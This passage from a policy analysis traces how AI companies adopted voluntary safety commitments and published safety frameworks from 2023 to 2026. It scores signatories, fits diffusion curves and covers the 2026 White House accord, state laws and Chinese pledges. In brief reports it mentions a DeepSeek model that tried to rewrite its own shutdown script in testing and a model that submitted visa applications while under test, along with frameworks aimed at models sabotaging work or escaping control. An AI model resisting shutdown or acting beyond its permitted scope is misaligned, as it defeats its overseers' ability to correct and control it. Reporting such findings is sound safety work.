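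However, the July signatories differ from the others in more than signing date. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. These six have the highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July signatory that is not a member, scored 36.7 percent, below the September average.

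Inflection is a poor test case, because it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. It was also the only July signatory that didn't reply when *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven about their progress after a year. But it is the only company that can be used to separate the effect of signing early from that of Forum membership, and its score gives no sign that signing early was enough. Membership also raised scores directly, since the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators.

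The September signatories are also in different businesses. Adobe sells design software, Palantir sells data analysis, and Scale AI supplies training data to other developers. Wang and colleagues concede that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as weight security for companies that largely do not build models. But the gap between the July and September signatories widens slightly if we leave out weight security and the watermarking points that many companies received by default. On the remaining 23 indicators, the July signatories average 68 percent and the September signatories 40 percent.

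Red-teaming for weapons risks may also be irrelevant for a company that makes less capable models. The gap in third-party reporting is harder to excuse, because any software company can pay outsiders to report flaws in its AI products, and several of these companies already ran such schemes for their other software. Salesforce cited its scheme as evidence that it had kept the commitment, but did not say the scheme covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

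Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, while OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Amazon and Meta.

The most serious objection to the scores is that they measure disclosure. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, choose not to disclose this for good reasons, and score zero. The scores can also overstate compliance. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

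For two of the commitments, though, a company can hardly comply without disclosing that it does. The public reporting commitment requires publication, and a reward scheme for third-party reports attracts none if nobody has heard of it. The September signatories trail by 15 points on public reporting and by 65 on third-party reporting, so secrecy may well explain some of the gap but cannot explain all of it.

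The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that signing changed anything. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years earned the same point as one that started because it had signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signatories' existing business better. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the difference between them, except for Apple, which had five months.

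The order of signing therefore predicts depth of adoption fairly well, but it is unlikely to be the cause. The companies that signed in September 2023 did less than those that signed earlier, probably because the companies closest to these practices signed first.

### Adoption in name

Some signatories may have adopted the commitments only symbolically. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a public commitment can give an illusion of significant action. Their scores cannot confirm it because they do not directly measure companies' conduct. Two older studies of other industries had better measures of conduct.

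Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a US Department of Energy programme with electric utilities that ran from 1995 to 2000 and aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. As a group, the utilities that joined did not cut their emissions significantly more than those that stayed out. Early joiners did cut theirs more, but late joiners' cooperation was mostly symbolic. This is close to what diffusion theory predicts for AI companies. The evidence is also much stronger than it is for AI companies, because emissions do not depend on what a utility chooses to publish and the utilities that never joined provide a comparison.

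*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined total quality management, a method for reducing errors and waste, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the method to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters copied the standard version and instead gained legitimacy, the approval of outsiders who expected a well-run hospital to have such a programme.

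The late hospitals looked more like the textbook than the early ones did, and they might have done well on a checklist of standard practices. The September signatories did badly on such a checklist, so they don't fit the hospital pattern, in which late adopters at least take care over appearances. Perhaps they saw little need to keep up appearances. Hospitals have to satisfy accreditors, but nobody checked on the White House commitments, and signing alone may have brought most of the available approval.

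In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford uses the term "safety washing" for pledges that mainly improve a company's image. He argues that competition makes such pledges hard to keep, because a company that cuts corners can move faster than rivals that don't. His main example of retreat is Google, which promised in 2018, after staff protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025. Google signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and has the third-highest score, so an early adopter with a good record on one set of promises can still withdraw another.

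Wildeford also gives reasons to value pledges that companies only partly keep. Airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily before American regulators made them compulsory. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that spreads widely enough can become a legal standard even for companies that never meant to follow it. These arguments are about what could happen, and they depend on the practice itself spreading, because signatures alone would give a court little to compare.

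### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the 2023 commitments in place. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

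The one-page accord sets out four voluntary steps. Each company is to adopt internal controls on its models, have an internal team monitor them, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and should stop it from breaking into computer systems. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

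*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, connects the accord with a series of security incidents, especially a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. The breach may have been the cue to action that preventive practices sometimes need. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had disregarded its staff's warnings about security months earlier, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. OpenAI had full marks for red-teaming in the scores for 2024. That score may have been right at the time, since the lapse came later, but it did not predict how the company would act under pressure.

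The accord spread among the companies differently from the 2023 commitments. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests. Much of the persuading took place between competitors, but because all six companies signed on the same day, a count of signatures by date would suggest only outside pressure.

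Five of the six had also signed in 2023: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in July, and Nvidia in September. The sixth, xAI, had not, although it had joined the commitments sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in July 2023, sent leaders to the lunch but did not sign.

| When the company signed the 2023 commitments | Companies | Signed the 2026 accord |
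|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 4 |
| September 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 1 | 0 |

This table does not prove that late adopters drop out more. A company that declines a second pledge has not withdrawn from the first, and a company that nobody invited has not declined anything. The accord also concerns the most advanced models, which most of the September 2023 signatories do not make.

Five companies signed both the White House commitments and the accord. The accord's internal controls overlap with the earlier promises on red-teaming and security, but its outside auditor and board committee have no counterpart among the 30 indicators. The closest is external red-teaming, in which outsiders test a model but do not judge how the company is run. The accord's four steps omit watermarking, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reporting. No signatory has renounced those earlier promises, so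 the accord has not formally replaced them, but it may do so in practice if officials and journalists ask only about the new ones.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies signing them, and open to public verification. The accord's signatories have more in common than those of the 2023 commitments, so its terms suit them better, and its auditors provide some of the monitoring that the earlier commitments lacked. But the auditors report to each company's own board, which does little for public verification. The accord had no deadlines or penalties when the companies signed it. Trump called it "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed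 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The government has followed up on this pledge more actively than on the last one. In October a White House task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter and told the companies to report incidents. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force's first action was prompted by a model that submitted visa applications while Anthropic was testing it. In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting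 of its board committee.

None of those dates had arrived by December 6, so the companies have so far only made more specific promises. It is easier to tell whether a company has kept these promises, which was seldom possible with the 2023 text. They are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet all of them before its auditor had examined any models.

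## Published safety frameworks: from one company to twelve

Publishing a safety framework takes more work than signing a pledge, because the developer has to write its own policy. Critics can then compare that policy with the company's conduct. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such documents in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and eleven other developers followed.

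*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these frameworks to study how they change, and gives the date of each developer's first version.

| Developer | First framework | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | 3 |
| Naver | June 17, 2024 | 4 |
| Magic | July 2, 2024 | 5 |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | 6 |
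| G42 | February 6, 2025 | 7 |
| Microsoft | February 8, 2025 | 8 |
| Amazon | February 9, 2025 | 9 |
| xAI | February 10, 2025 | 10 |
| Cohere | February 11, 2025 | 11 |
| Nvidia | February 17, 2025 | 12 |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Magic is a start-up that builds coding models, and G42 is an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI called the first version of its framework a beta, and xAI called its first a draft.

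The same twelve companies were on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by March 2025. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, when it updated its comparison of the documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu also counts twelve in September 2026, but that paper is about revisions and describes no search for newcomers, so it could have missed a company that published its first framework in 2026.

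### The promise made in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. All twelve companies that published frameworks are among the twenty signatories.

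AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. A company must assess the risks of its models before releasing them, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. It must also assign responsibility for these steps within the company and tell the public how it is carrying them out. A preamble repeats most of the 2023 White House list, including red-teaming, security for model weights and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

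The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory well behind the leaders could argue that it had no models that required a framework. The White House text of July 2023 was similarly limited in scope.

Seven of the twelve companies published their frameworks within two weeks of each other, six by the deadline at the end of the Paris summit and Nvidia six days after it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight signatories had published no framework. Some of the February documents were also thin. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that a more complete version came six months late. A week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen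 signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before the pledge. Naver and Magic published theirs soon after it, more than half a year before the deadline.

### Fitting the S-curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which is the Bass equation with no outside influence ($p = 0$) and a ceiling that the data can set:

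$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - m)}}$$

$N$ is the number of companies with a framework, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the steepness and $m$ is the midpoint, the time when the curve reaches half the ceiling and rises fastest. Time $t$ is measured in quarters from the end of September 2023. Fitting the curve means finding the $K$, $r$ and $m$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the count at the thirteen quarter-ends from September 2023 to September 2026.

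The best-fitting values are roughly $K = 12.5$, $r = 0.75$ and $m = 4.4$. At the end of 2024, $t$ is 5, so the exponent is $-0.75 \times 0.6 = -0.45$ and the curve gives $12.5 / (1 + 0.638) = 7.6$ companies. The true number was 5, and the squared gap is 6.9.

The table compares this curve with two alternatives that jump at the Paris deadline. The plain step is flat before and after the jump, while the line with a step rises steadily before the jump.

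| End of | Companies counted | S-curve | Plain step | Line with a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| March 2024 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| June 2024 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| September 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| December 2024 | 5 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| March 2025 | 12 | 9.6 | 12 | 12 |
| June 2025 | 12 | 10.9 | 12 | 12 |
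| September 2025 | 12 | 11.7 | 12 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 12.1 | 12 | 12 |
| March 2026 | 12 | 12.3 | 12 | 12 |
| June 2026 | 12 | 12.4 | 12 | 12 |
| September 2026 | 12 | 12.5 | 12 | 12 |
| **Sum of squared gaps** | | **16.6** | **14.8** | **1.1** |

Even the plain step fits slightly better than the S-curve, with two adjustable numbers instead of three, because its date comes from the Seoul text. The line with a step also has three, and its error is about a fifteenth of the S-curve's. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the shape after seeing the data, and the thirteen counts reflect only twelve events, too few for a serious statistical test. Still, three-quarters of the S-curve's error comes from the quarter-ends on either side of the deadline, because a smooth curve has to spread the jump over several months. The curve is steepest in early November 2024, in the middle of seven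 months in which no company published a framework.

Those seven months fit diffusion theory poorly for another reason. Rogers puts takeoff at 10 to 25 percent adoption, which is two to five of the twenty companies. The count reached five in July 2024 but didn't rise again until the deadline approached.

Imitation may still have mattered indirectly. The Seoul text called for capability thresholds and for conditions under which a company would halt, and the earliest frameworks already had both. So the governments seem to have turned a practice that three companies had begun into an expectation for twenty. The first of the four predictions, that uptake is S-shaped, is half right. Uptake started slowly, at a little under one company per quarter, as it does when companies imitate each other, but the later rapid growth looks like the result of outside pressure.

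### A ceiling that moves with the last data point

The second prediction is that uptake slows near a ceiling. Seven of the counts are twelve, so a ceiling is easy to fit once they are included. The next table shows what the same method would have predicted earlier, by repeating the fit without the later counts.

| Last count used | Companies at that date | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5 | 6 |
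| March 2025 | 12 | none |
| June 2025 | 12 | 26 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 13.5 |
| September 2026 | 12 | 12.5 |

At the end of 2024, the curve suggested that adoption was nearly complete, with five adopters out of a possible six. The number of adopters more than doubled in the next seven weeks. With the March 2025 count included, growth still appears to be accelerating, so the best fit has no finite ceiling. After one more quarter, in which the count did not change, the estimated ceiling is 26, which is more than the number of signatories, and ceilings from 20 to 36 fit nearly as well.

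The estimated ceiling falls to about twelve only because no new company published a framework after the count reached twelve, so by then it is hardly a forecast. Researchers found a milder version of this problem with solar panels and heat pumps, where curves fitted to short records tended to level off too low.

Growth also stopped abruptly, whereas the equation predicts a gradual slowdown. Seven companies published in two weeks and none followed in the next eighteen months, although eight of the twenty had yet to act. The deadline explains this stagnation better than saturation does. Companies that wanted to keep the promise on time had done so, and there was no new deadline to work towards.

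Rogers's adopter categories are no more helpful with a group this small. Applied to twenty companies, his percentages give 0.5 innovators, 2.7 early adopters, 6.8 companies in each of the two majorities and 3.2 laggards. The first three groups total ten, so the line between early and late majority falls between xAI and Cohere, which published one day apart. The three laggards would have to come from companies that have published nothing and so can't be ranked by date.

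Rogers's cutoffs work a little better when applied to the actual dates. The twelve companies' average publication date is September 24, 2024, with a standard deviation of 179 days. Anthropic is then an innovator by less than two weeks, OpenAI is an early adopter, and Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic are in the early majority. The seven companies that published in February are all in the late majority, and there are no laggards. This puts the companies that published together in the same group, but that grouping was already clear from the dates.

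### What early and late publishers put in

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. One is capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. Another is full capability elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough that the results don't understate what it can do. A third, conditions for halting development, is one form of the pause promise. The table adds a split between the five developers that published by July 2024 and the seven that published in February 2025.

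| Element | All twelve | First five | February seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Accountability | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| A policy for updates | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 | 4 |
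| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The first five have an average of 7.8 of the nine elements, and the seven from February have an average of 7.1. The difference is in the direction of the third prediction, that a late cluster adopts less deeply, but it is small. The gap between early and late signatories of the White House commitments was much larger.

Both groups vary widely around their averages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements, and so do Meta, G42 and Microsoft, which published just before the deadline. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five, and Cohere four. A February 2025 publication date therefore doesn't indicate whether a company's framework is among the most or least complete.

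The comparison also favours the early publishers a little. METR looked at the versions in force in late 2025, by which time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all rewritten their frameworks at least once. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have only ever published one version, according to Zhu's list. (xAI had some help here too, since METR used its August version and not the draft with the placeholders.)

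Some companies score low because they have a different idea of what a framework is for. Cohere's framework covers harms its customers might face now (malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code) and has no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Rogers would probably have called this re-invention. A critic could reply that the Seoul promise was specifically about severe risks, so a company that leaves them out has adopted little of the practice besides its name.

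A bigger problem is that METR's table records only whether a framework includes an element, and a sentence or two may be enough to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a far more demanding scale of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Cohere scores low on both measures, but six companies with full marks in METR's table scored no more than 34 percent on the stricter scale.

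The two measures can differ widely, as they do on accountability. METR's table lists it as present in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a zero for internal audit and found that only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose main job is risk. They also found phrases such as "may consider" in statements about decisions as important as pausing development, which make it hard to tell later whether a company broke a commitment.

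Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is strict for a field only a few years old. But they calculate that a company combining the best practices found among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The low scores are therefore only partly due to a lack of knowledge about how to write a better framework. Neither scale measures conduct, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework.

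### From a choice to a duty

California made safety frameworks a legal requirement for some developers when it passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It has the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

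New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds and also requires large developers to publish a framework. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both considered and dropped.

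The European Union requires frameworks less directly. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, normally those whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act scheduled enforcement for a year later. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which requires a framework. The Code requires the developer to give this framework to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish theirs. A developer could therefore satisfy the EU with a framework that doesn't appear in any public count.

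| Rule | In effect | Who must have a framework | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since August 2025 | signatories with systemic-risk models | the AI Office |
| SB 53, California | January 1, 2026 | large frontier developers | the public |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 1, 2027 | large frontier developers | the public |

It is hard to tell which companies the American laws cover. Using public estimates of training compute in May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the $10^{26}$ threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic nevertheless treated SB 53 as applying to it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the questions California still has to settle in carrying out the law include which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks should be.

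The laws seem to have added no companies to the count of twelve. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes the analyst Jessica Ji, who thought the companies in question were "basically already doing these things". But legal deadlines appear to have prompted companies to rewrite their frameworks, much as the Paris deadline had prompted first publication. xAI issued a new framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

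### Anthropic's second document

On December 19, 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest framework, to comply. The new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new framework serves SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

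There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so ambitious promises carry more legal risk than modest ones. If one document served both purposes, a cautious lawyer would want to remove any promise the company was not sure it could keep. A separate voluntary policy could still include those promises.

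Gallagher draws the opposite lesson from the same incentive. In her account, the compliance document is much thinner than the voluntary one and sets out tiers of risk without binding safeguards for them, so nobody can enforce the detailed promises. Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection covers only commitments in the compliance document, and two months later Anthropic weakened its pause promise in the voluntary one.

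The compliance framework has also changed quickly, with four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the first three were no longer available on the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check Anthropic's published list of changes against the old texts.

SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within thirty days and justify the change. The EU Code requires a review at least once a year and a changelog with each update. Neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. Zhu found that developers' published accounts of eight revisions left out 30 percent of the material changes and identified another 34 percent only vaguely. The share was slightly higher for revisions made after SB 53 took effect, but eight revisions are too few to say much about the law's influence.

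### What the count measures after 2025

Until the end of 2025, American law did not require any company in the running total to have a safety framework. Since then, the total has included both required and voluntary frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to have one, so theirs show only that they obey the law. Having one is still voluntary for small developers such as Magic, which is unlikely to reach the law's revenue threshold.

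The law makes both new adoptions and departures harder to interpret. If the total rises in 2027, it will most likely be because another company has crossed the thresholds for compute and revenue, which would not show that the practice had started to spread by imitation again. The prediction that abandonment is concentrated among late adopters can only be tested on companies that are free to drop their frameworks, and a covered developer cannot do so without breaking the law. In the Bass equation with drop-out, the law pushes $d$ close to zero for those companies, whatever they think of the practice.

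The developers still free to withdraw their frameworks are mostly the smaller ones, and several of them published late. If one of them withdrew its framework, that would appear to support the prediction, even if large early adopters were just as disenchanted and kept theirs only because they had to. Anthropic could withdraw its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the count would still be twelve as long as it kept its compliance framework.

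## Companies without a framework: laggards or a different route

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no safety framework for severe risks when METR listed them in March 2025, and the same eight still had none that December. Two of them had published related documents. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on the user's own device. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, never signed in Seoul and so never promised a framework, but DeepSeek published one on December 3, 2026.

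The table gives the latest known position of all ten companies and the reason that seems to fit each best. The December 2025 entries come from METR, and the June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which used evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Latest known position | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | no framework, December 2025 | left frontier development |
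| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | no framework, December 2025 | has not acted |
| IBM | summary of existing practices, December 2025 | partial adoption |
| Samsung | framework for on-device AI only, December 2025 | partial adoption |
| Mistral AI (France) | no public framework, June 2026 | may have filed one with the EU |
| 01.AI | no framework, December 2025 | national scheme |
| MiniMax | no framework, December 2025 | national scheme |
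| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | no framework, June 2026 | national scheme |
| Alibaba | no framework, June 2026 | national scheme |
| DeepSeek | published a policy, December 2026 | national scheme, then its own framework |

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after losing most of its staff to Microsoft, so it probably had little prospect of building a frontier model by the time its framework was due. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral and IBM as signatories of the EU's Code. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have submitted one that no public count includes.

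### Testing for a laggard cluster

Rogers's laggards have few resources and adopt last. Alibaba, IBM and Samsung are not short of money, and most of the companies that published no framework signed early. Six of those eight companies are among the first sixteen Seoul signatories on the British government's list, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. That is 38 percent of the first sixteen, compared with two of the four that joined later (50 percent), but four companies are too few for the difference to mean anything. The two later signatories that did not publish, 01.AI and MiniMax, also had little time. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more Chinese companies to the list on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

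Nationality predicts which companies published a framework better than timing does. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by December 2025, while twelve of the other seventeen had. If the eight non-publishers had been drawn at random from the twenty signatories, all three Chinese companies would be among them about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only three companies and the pattern was visible before anyone did the calculation, but it is a reason to look at what Chinese developers were doing instead.

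### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

On December 24, 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, along with the three Chinese companies that also signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the initial list.

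The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Each company promises to set up a safety team with a designated leader, test its models before release, protect training and user data, secure its infrastructure, tell the public what its models can and cannot do, and study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots.

Much of this resembles the Seoul text, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text, since some of the language is identical. The Chinese text contains more on data and infrastructure and has a clause on open-source releases. The Seoul text is mainly about red lines and what a company does when it reaches one. The Chinese signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they don't promise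 to withhold a model that crosses one. They also don't promise to publish a framework, so a company could keep all six commitments and still be on METR's list of non-publishers.

The government link gives the Chinese commitments some weight. Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so signatories have reason to expect their pledges to become regulation. CAICT also followed up by asking the companies to report on their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025, and referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Concordia AI. In July 2025 it released test results for fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. But it anonymised most of the results, as the newsletter ChinAI notes, so readers can't tell which company's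 models are riskier. In February 2026 CAICT revised its tests to focus more on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

Sources disagree about how well the companies have kept these commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second, slightly expanded round in July 2025, and that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it. A reader commenting below the article called it highly misleading, saying that the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others disclosed that same month how they had carried out the first. If the comment is correct, it rebuts the claim about DeepSeek but not the one about Seoul.

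The national scheme reasonably explains why Alibaba has no framework, since the company made no other commitment. That explanation is weak for 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, because they signed both texts and one of those texts commits them to having a framework.

### DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek's document is a twelve-page summary of an internal policy. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how the company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers.

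- **L1** models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may release their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2** models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best closed ones. They need a further analysis against risk red lines, and a new ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the release of their weights.
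- **L3** models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek may release their weights only if the committee approves and the remaining risk is well short of the red lines.

These tiers depend on what competitors have released. A model in L2 this year could drop to L1 next year because another company released stronger weights, and it would then no longer need the red-line analysis, despite being no safer. The rationale is that releasing a model adds little danger when an equally capable one is already available. But if each company measures itself against the last release, the whole field's capabilities can rise together.

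DeepSeek's policy treats offering a model as a hosted service and releasing its weights as separate decisions. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the filters on DeepSeek's own servers are not part of the released weights, so the company tests every model it plans to open-source with the filters off. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with filters and 40 percent without. That finding could have prompted the policy, though a company would probably need more than a week to write one and set up a committee.

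DeepSeek's policy has both Chinese and foreign precedents. It uses red-line categories from a framework, first published in July 2025, that Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists the four risks that the EU's Code makes compulsory. The policy's four are almost identical, except that the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek faced no deadline like the one in Paris, so its policy looks more like the spread of an idea between peers than most of the February 2025 frameworks do.

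Other Chinese developers have taken safety measures without publishing a framework. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. In December MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*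 noted a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Kimi that autumn.

This is the reverse of symbolic adoption, because Z.ai and MiniMax did something a framework might have required without having one. A framework would still have been useful, because without one nobody outside Z.ai can tell what test result would have extended the two weeks to two months.

### Open weights and deference to the state

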